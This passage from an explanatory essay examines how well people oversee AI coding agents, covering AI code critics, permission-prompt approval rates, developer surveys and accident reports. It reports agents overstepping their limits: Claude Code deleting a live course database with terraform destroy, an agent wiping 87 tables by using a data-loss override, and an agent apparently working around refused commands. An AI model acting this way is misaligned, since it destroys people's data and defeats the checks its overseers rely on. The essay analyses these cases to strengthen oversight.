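| Review catches nothing and people undo fewer defects | 10% | 0% | 10% | 1% |

The last row is plausible when AI writes most of the code. If fewer people read a change, fewer people know it well enough to trace a later problem back to it. Developers with a fast coding agent may also write a fix instead of undoing the original change. At the company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones, because they had no data from the company's issue tracker.

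The researchers did check what developers worked on in the two weeks after their AI-authored changes were merged. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to start a new feature there. But this comparison couldn't link fixes to the files the earlier change had touched, and it would miss fixes by colleagues and defects that surfaced a month later. A vulnerability may sit in the code for years before anyone exploits it, without adding to the revert rate during that time.

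Even at a flat defect rate, if the volume of changes triples, three times as many defective changes reach the shared code. He and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, and say they can't rule out some harm to quality. The company could have measured what review caught by planting defects in a sample of pull requests and removing, before release, any that reviewers missed, or by having experts examine a random sample of merged changes.

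### AI critics as aids to reviewers

When code arrives faster than people can read it, one remedy is a second model that points out problems. OpenAI trained models called CriticGPT to do this. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when the code contained naturally occurring AI errors. The models also found more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

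The critics also invented bugs, which could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer invented ones. The people in these teams therefore helped mainly by filtering out false alarms, and found few additional bugs themselves.

Tufano and colleagues tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, in the same role. They planted 48 issues, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors, in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. For some reviews, the developers worked from scratch. For others, they started from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that correctly identified every planted issue, which the researchers passed off as automatically generated.

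| Starting point | Planted issues in the final review (median) | Distinct lines that reviewers commented on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 371 |
| A perfect review | 100% | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers added very little. If they had searched as well as those who worked alone, and had missed issues independently of GPT-4, their final reviews would have contained about

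1 − (0.50 × 0.58) = 71%

of the planted issues. Overlap between what people and the model find would lower this figure, but the results suggest that much of the possible benefit disappeared because reviewers stopped searching elsewhere. They concentrated on the lines that the model had commented on. In one program, for example, GPT-4 missed a serious error in which a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16. A reviewer who mostly follows the model's comments is unlikely to find an error like that.

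The developers kept an average of 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, but many of these were minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3, and gave the model's additional findings an average of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues. The final reviews became longer without catching more of the serious problems. Even the perfect review saved no time, because the developers still had to check each comment against the code. Neither kind of AI review made them more confident.

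Both studies are consistent with the person mostly passing on what the critic finds. If so, a team does well when the critic is better than its human partner, as CriticGPT was, and gains little when the critic finds about as much as a person would. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so they would probably find more of these planted issues. It's less certain that people would search harder for what the models missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) benchmarks newer AI reviewers but still cites a controlled study with these findings as a caution against trusting such reviewers too much.

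Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted their own. This would keep the reviewer's search independent, much as judging a case before seeing an AI's advice reduces automation bias. But it would take the reviewer at least as long as working alone, so a team that turned to AI because it had too much to review would find it hard to adopt.

Reviewers may also judge a critic by the quality of its comments, which reveals little about what it misses. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of pull requests that each contain one known defect, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the defects. Someone who used it every day could reasonably come to trust it because most of its comments were useful.

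Its silence would be nearly worthless as evidence of safety. Suppose that 20% of changes contain a serious defect and that the tool never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing serious, the chance that the change is defective is still

(0.20 × 0.919) / (0.20 × 0.919 + 0.80) ≈ 19%

A critic that found 90% of such defects would reduce the figure to about 2%. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company began using AI review and automatic approval for some pull requests. Whether that was safe depends on the share of these defects that the review catches, which the merge and revert figures don't measure.

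## Usage records, surveys and accident reports

Usage records, surveys and accident reports come from people who have something of their own to lose, but they give only indirect evidence of how well those people judge an agent's actions. In ordinary work, usually nobody knows which approvals are wrong, whereas researchers do know in an experiment with planted commands or defects.

### Single commands and whole plans

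Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. A plan describes the work Claude would do, and the user accepts or rejects it as a whole. Anthropic had reported a 93% approval rate for prompts in an earlier post.

Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that users examine plans but click through many prompts by reflex. Alternatively, users may rarely have a reason to refuse a command but often have a reason to change a plan. Claude can misread the goal, plan to do too much or choose an approach that the user dislikes, and rejecting the plan wastes little work if Claude hasn't carried it out yet. These objections aren't about danger, so the 39% doesn't show that people would spot a harmful plan.

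Some of the company's other figures suggest that most prompts are safe. Its classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, and Anthropic counted those blocks as false alarms. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers agents that other companies build on its models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Both samples include actions that would never have triggered a prompt, so dangerous actions could be several times more common among those that do. Even so, a careful reviewer would probably approve the great majority of prompts.

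The experiment with planted commands supports the view that people approve prompts by reflex, since testers approved most of the dangerous ones. Both explanations are probably right. Someone who has answered hundreds of safe prompts has little reason to keep reading them, and on most days approving them unread does no damage.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions for which users had switched the prompts off. According to the August post, 62% of users had at some point bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run unasked. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which allows almost anything, because an agent can put any operation into a Python program. Anyone who writes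 such a rule approves a whole class of future actions, so they need to foresee much more than someone who approves one command. If the actions that these settings let through counted as approvals, the rate would be higher than 97%.

### From approving to interrupting

The autonomy study also examined how oversight changes with experience. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that this share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

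Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. The company sees the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring.

Similar figures could arise even if nobody had become more watchful. Suppose that all interruptions happened in automatically approved sessions, and that these sessions had as many turns as the others. New users would then have interrupted 25% of the turns in such sessions (5 ÷ 20), and experienced users at most 22.5% (9 ÷ 40). The assumption is extreme, but under it the overall rate rises only because more sessions are automatically approved. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from those who stopped after ten even in their first sessions.

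Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. In the breakdown that The Decoder reproduces, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. The other listed reasons are that users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories don't separate these from ordinary disagreements about code.

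*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions from outside Anthropic, reports similar interruption rates of 3.5% to 5.2% of Claude Code turns, depending on how much of the coding the user left to the agent. But users objected to the agent's response after about 46% of their instructions. The three rates come from different groups of users, but people seem to object to plans and results far more often than to single commands. They can compare a plan or a result with what they wanted, which is harder to do with a command in the middle of a task.

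### Harm in sessions already flagged

Anthropic also compared the harm in real sessions under manual approval and under its classifier. It started with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and used only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

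Harmful actions with a severity of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the classifier's sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which matters if the pipeline flags one kind of session more often. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, for example, it would flag 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 classifier sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The pipeline could plausibly flag classifier sessions more often, because Claude works for longer stretches in them and a blocked attempt might still trigger a flag. Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions flagged of each kind, or the number of sessions it graded.

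Users also chose how to supervise Claude, and their choice may have depended on the work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Developers who follow this advice will use manual approval for their riskiest work, where a mistake is more likely to reach a severity of 7. The comparison would then make manual approval look worse than it is.

The grading is also uncertain, because the grading model may overlook the same dangers as the classifier and so give low scores to the harms that the classifier let through. It would help if people who didn't know which arrangement was in use graded a sample of sessions, but the post mentions no such check.

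Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The same post promotes the classifier to business customers with the claim that adopters produce about 25% more pull requests. The flagged-session comparison is weaker evidence than the planted commands, and mainly shows that people approved a fair number of seriously harmful actions in real work.

### How developers judge a request

Usage records show which button people pressed but not why. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permission requests, and they could choose more than one answer:

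| How they handle a permission request | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read it carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim it | 33.6% |
| Check which file it names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, so they read none of the code and only tested it before release.

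The practitioners judged requests mainly by their type, their scope and their fit with the task. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and about four in five were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or had clearly limited access. About three-quarters (76.6%) were stricter when a request would write, delete or raise the agent's privileges, and 63.6% were stricter when they hadn't expected the request. Some said they would never grant certain kinds of access, such as access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full control of the operating system (56.1%).

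These rules of thumb, like lending a credential for one command only, spare a developer from predicting consequences. But they give little protection against a harmful action that looks routine and suits the task. They also depend on the request being accurate, and 62.6% of respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Yet in the same survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did.

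Users can't always tell what a refusal has prevented. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee suspected that it had found a way around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether the new approach respected them. In such cases, the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach, while the permission system recorded only the refusal of one command. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users specify whether they are refusing the command or the approach.

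### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about both how they review code and how they approve actions. The developers said how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so was lowest for reading passwords and other secrets (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%).

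| Group of developers | Often approve at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all AI-written code | 61% (64 of 105) |
| Review code less carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |
| Know of a security or privacy problem involving agents | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Know of none | 43% (20 of 46) |

The gap between the first two groups could easily be chance, so developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more likely, if at all, to look closely at the commands an agent ran while writing it. But people who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of code changes, were less likely to unthinkingly approve destructive commands, changes to production settings or access to secrets and private data. They may be more careful people, or a diff may give them something definite to check before they approve.

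Respondents who were aware of past problems tended to review requests less carefully. This could be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types without close review more often than others. The reason isn't clear from the survey. Some of them may rely on other protections, or watch the agent as it works and treat the prompts as a formality.

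Only 41 of the 203 developers (20%) said they logged or audited the agent's actions, while 67.0% of respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they checked reasoning traces or logs. The two questions differ, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. A person can read the commands as they scroll past without keeping a record that anyone could examine later, and 57.9% of Salerno's respondents said they wanted such a record. In that survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, but reviewing changed files can't reveal an action that changed no files, such as sending a password to an outside service.

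Both studies rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour. People probably describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true rates of skimming and default approval may be higher than reported. Wu and colleagues recruited partly through social media and kept 203 of 583 submissions, rejecting most of the others because people had answered too quickly to be credible. They point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

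Wu and colleagues end with four hypotheses that their survey did not test:

- Showing the effects of an action in advance leads to better decisions, not just more confident ones.
- Developers who watch and interrupt an agent review its prompts less closely.
- Review becomes less careful as requests accumulate within a session.
- Demanding supervision leads people to approve code they don't fully understand.

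Other evidence bears on some of these hypotheses. Anthropic's testers refused fewer planted commands later in their sessions, which fits the hypothesis about accumulating requests. Automatic approval and interruptions both rose, which fits the hypothesis about watching, but Anthropic didn't measure how closely anyone read a prompt. The last hypothesis is relevant to Wu's survey, where half of respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Respondents who found it demanding to monitor agents alongside other work agreed with this more often. The correlation was weak (0.24), though, and approving such code could instead be what made monitoring demanding, since code that a person never understood is harder to supervise later.

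### The course platform that an agent deleted

Surveys average over many decisions, but a detailed accident report can follow one chain of decisions and show what the person knew at each point. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how Claude Code deleted the platform behind his online courses on the night of 26 February 2026. The platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

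Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data engineering teaching community DataTalks.Club, was using the agent to move a new website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The move used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

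Grigorev added in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts. He could watch and interrupt the agent, but it didn't wait for his approval before any step.

| Step | What Grigorev could see | What he was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts the changes on his new laptop | About a hundred new resources, where he expected five or six | The state file, which he soon realised was still on his old computer |
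| It deletes the duplicates one by one | Its report that it has identified them | Confirmation that it has finished |
| He points it to an archive from the old computer | The archive, which he knows contains the old state file | The agent replaces the current state file with the one in the archive |
| It runs `terraform destroy` | The command, and the reason that Terraform should remove what Terraform created | The state file now lists the live platform |

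The loss became predictable at the third step. Before then, the state file on the laptop listed only what Terraform had just created there, so destroying everything in it should have spared the live platform. Once the agent swapped the files, anyone who knew about the swap and understood Terraform could have predicted the result. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, told Rootly that he would never have unpacked that file and then run the command by hand, because he knows exactly what that does.

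Grigorev therefore had the skill to foresee the harm, but he lacked one fact because he hadn't noticed the agent unpacking the archive. A prompt before the last step would have made him pause, but he would probably have approved the command if the prompt had contained only that command and the agent's reason, since he had read both and found them logical. He needed a list of what the command would delete. Terraform normally prints such a list and waits for confirmation, but in his timeline Grigorev blames an "auto-approve" command, and that option skips the wait.

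By Grigorev's account, the setup mistake on the new laptop led to the duplicates but not the deletion. The live platform became vulnerable when the agent restored the correct state file, which turned `terraform destroy` from a fairly safe command into a disastrous one. A reviewer who had checked the command ten minutes earlier and found it harmless would have been right at the time. Fortune (2026) instead gave the setup mistake as the root cause, reporting that it left the automation with the wrong information about what was safe to delete.

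Grigorev at first stayed calm about the lost database because AWS made a copy every night. He didn't know that deleting the database would delete those copies too. Watching the agent more closely wouldn't have told him this, so with the backups, he failed because he couldn't predict the consequence. AWS still held a hidden copy and restored it after 24 hours, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

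Afterwards he stopped letting his agents run Terraform commands, and he now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself. He also switched on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and set up backups that survive the loss of the database. These changes protect him even if he misreads a plan. He told Rootly that the agent should not have been able to reach the live database, but he kept both projects in one AWS account because full separation was too much work for one person.

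### A wrong database and an open workspace

Prisma, which makes database tools for programmers, describes a less detailed case. An agent asked to add one field to a database deleted 87 tables, because the project's settings file pointed at the production database and the tool didn't check. When the tool stops an automated run to warn about data loss, its error message includes the option that overrides the warning, such as `--accept-data-loss`. Prisma blames the accident on agents' tendency to follow such messages.

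The name of the option should have worried anyone who saw the final command. But developers often accept data loss in test databases, and the command wouldn't have shown which database it would change. The harm was predictable as soon as the agent proposed the override, but only to someone who had also opened the settings file. Prisma doesn't say whether anyone saw the command, so its account doesn't show whether a reviewer failed to look or lacked the evidence. Neither explanation involves predicting the agent's later behaviour.

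One of Salerno's interviewees described a smaller mishap. They gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The interviewee could see how broad the access was when granting it, but not which unwanted edits would follow. This is closest to a failure of prediction, although only the details were unpredictable. Anyone could have foreseen that an agent with access to every project might change any of them, and limiting its access to one folder would have prevented the problem.

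In both database accidents, the decisive fact was about the command's target and already existed when the command ran. A prompt that named the affected database, or listed the resources the command would delete, might have prevented either accident. But we can't tell from two cases how many accidents are of this kind, and accounts like these are probably easier to write when one missing fact explains the whole accident.

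### Harms that nobody writes up

Accident reports also leave out nearly all the harms that reviewers prevented, so we can't calculate from them how often reviewers fail. Suppose one company's reviewers face 1,000 dangerous requests and refuse 990 of them, while another's face ten and approve them all. If every approved request causes an accident, both companies will have ten to report, even though the first company's reviewers caught 99% of the dangerous requests and the second's caught none.

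The published reports are also unrepresentative. People are more likely to publish an account of an accident when it was dramatic, when they recovered from it and when their employer doesn't object. Grigorev, for example, works for himself, got his data back and writes a newsletter. A company that lost customer records without the public noticing has good reasons not to disclose it.

Prevented harms are sometimes reported. The August post describes three that Anthropic's classifier stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. But the post promotes the product that prevented these harms, and it doesn't list comparable harms that people prevented.

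A small collection that Anthropic used to test the classifier comes closer to recording what people catch. It contains 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what an employee wanted, and that either the employee refused or someone flagged later. Anthropic doesn't say how many belong to each group. If it did, and if it searched equally thoroughly for harmful actions that employees approved, it could estimate how often its staff catch such actions in real work. The classifier missed 17% of the 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, for instance because "clean up the PR" seemed to cover overwriting the project's history.

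Interviews can recover other near misses. One of Salerno's participants recalled an agent that asked to delete the computer's entire C drive, an incident that is unlikely to have reached the press. Grigorev's report also includes a harm he prevented. Before the deletion, he noticed that the list of new resources made no sense, stopped the agent and asked why. He would have had no accident to report if nothing else had gone wrong that night.
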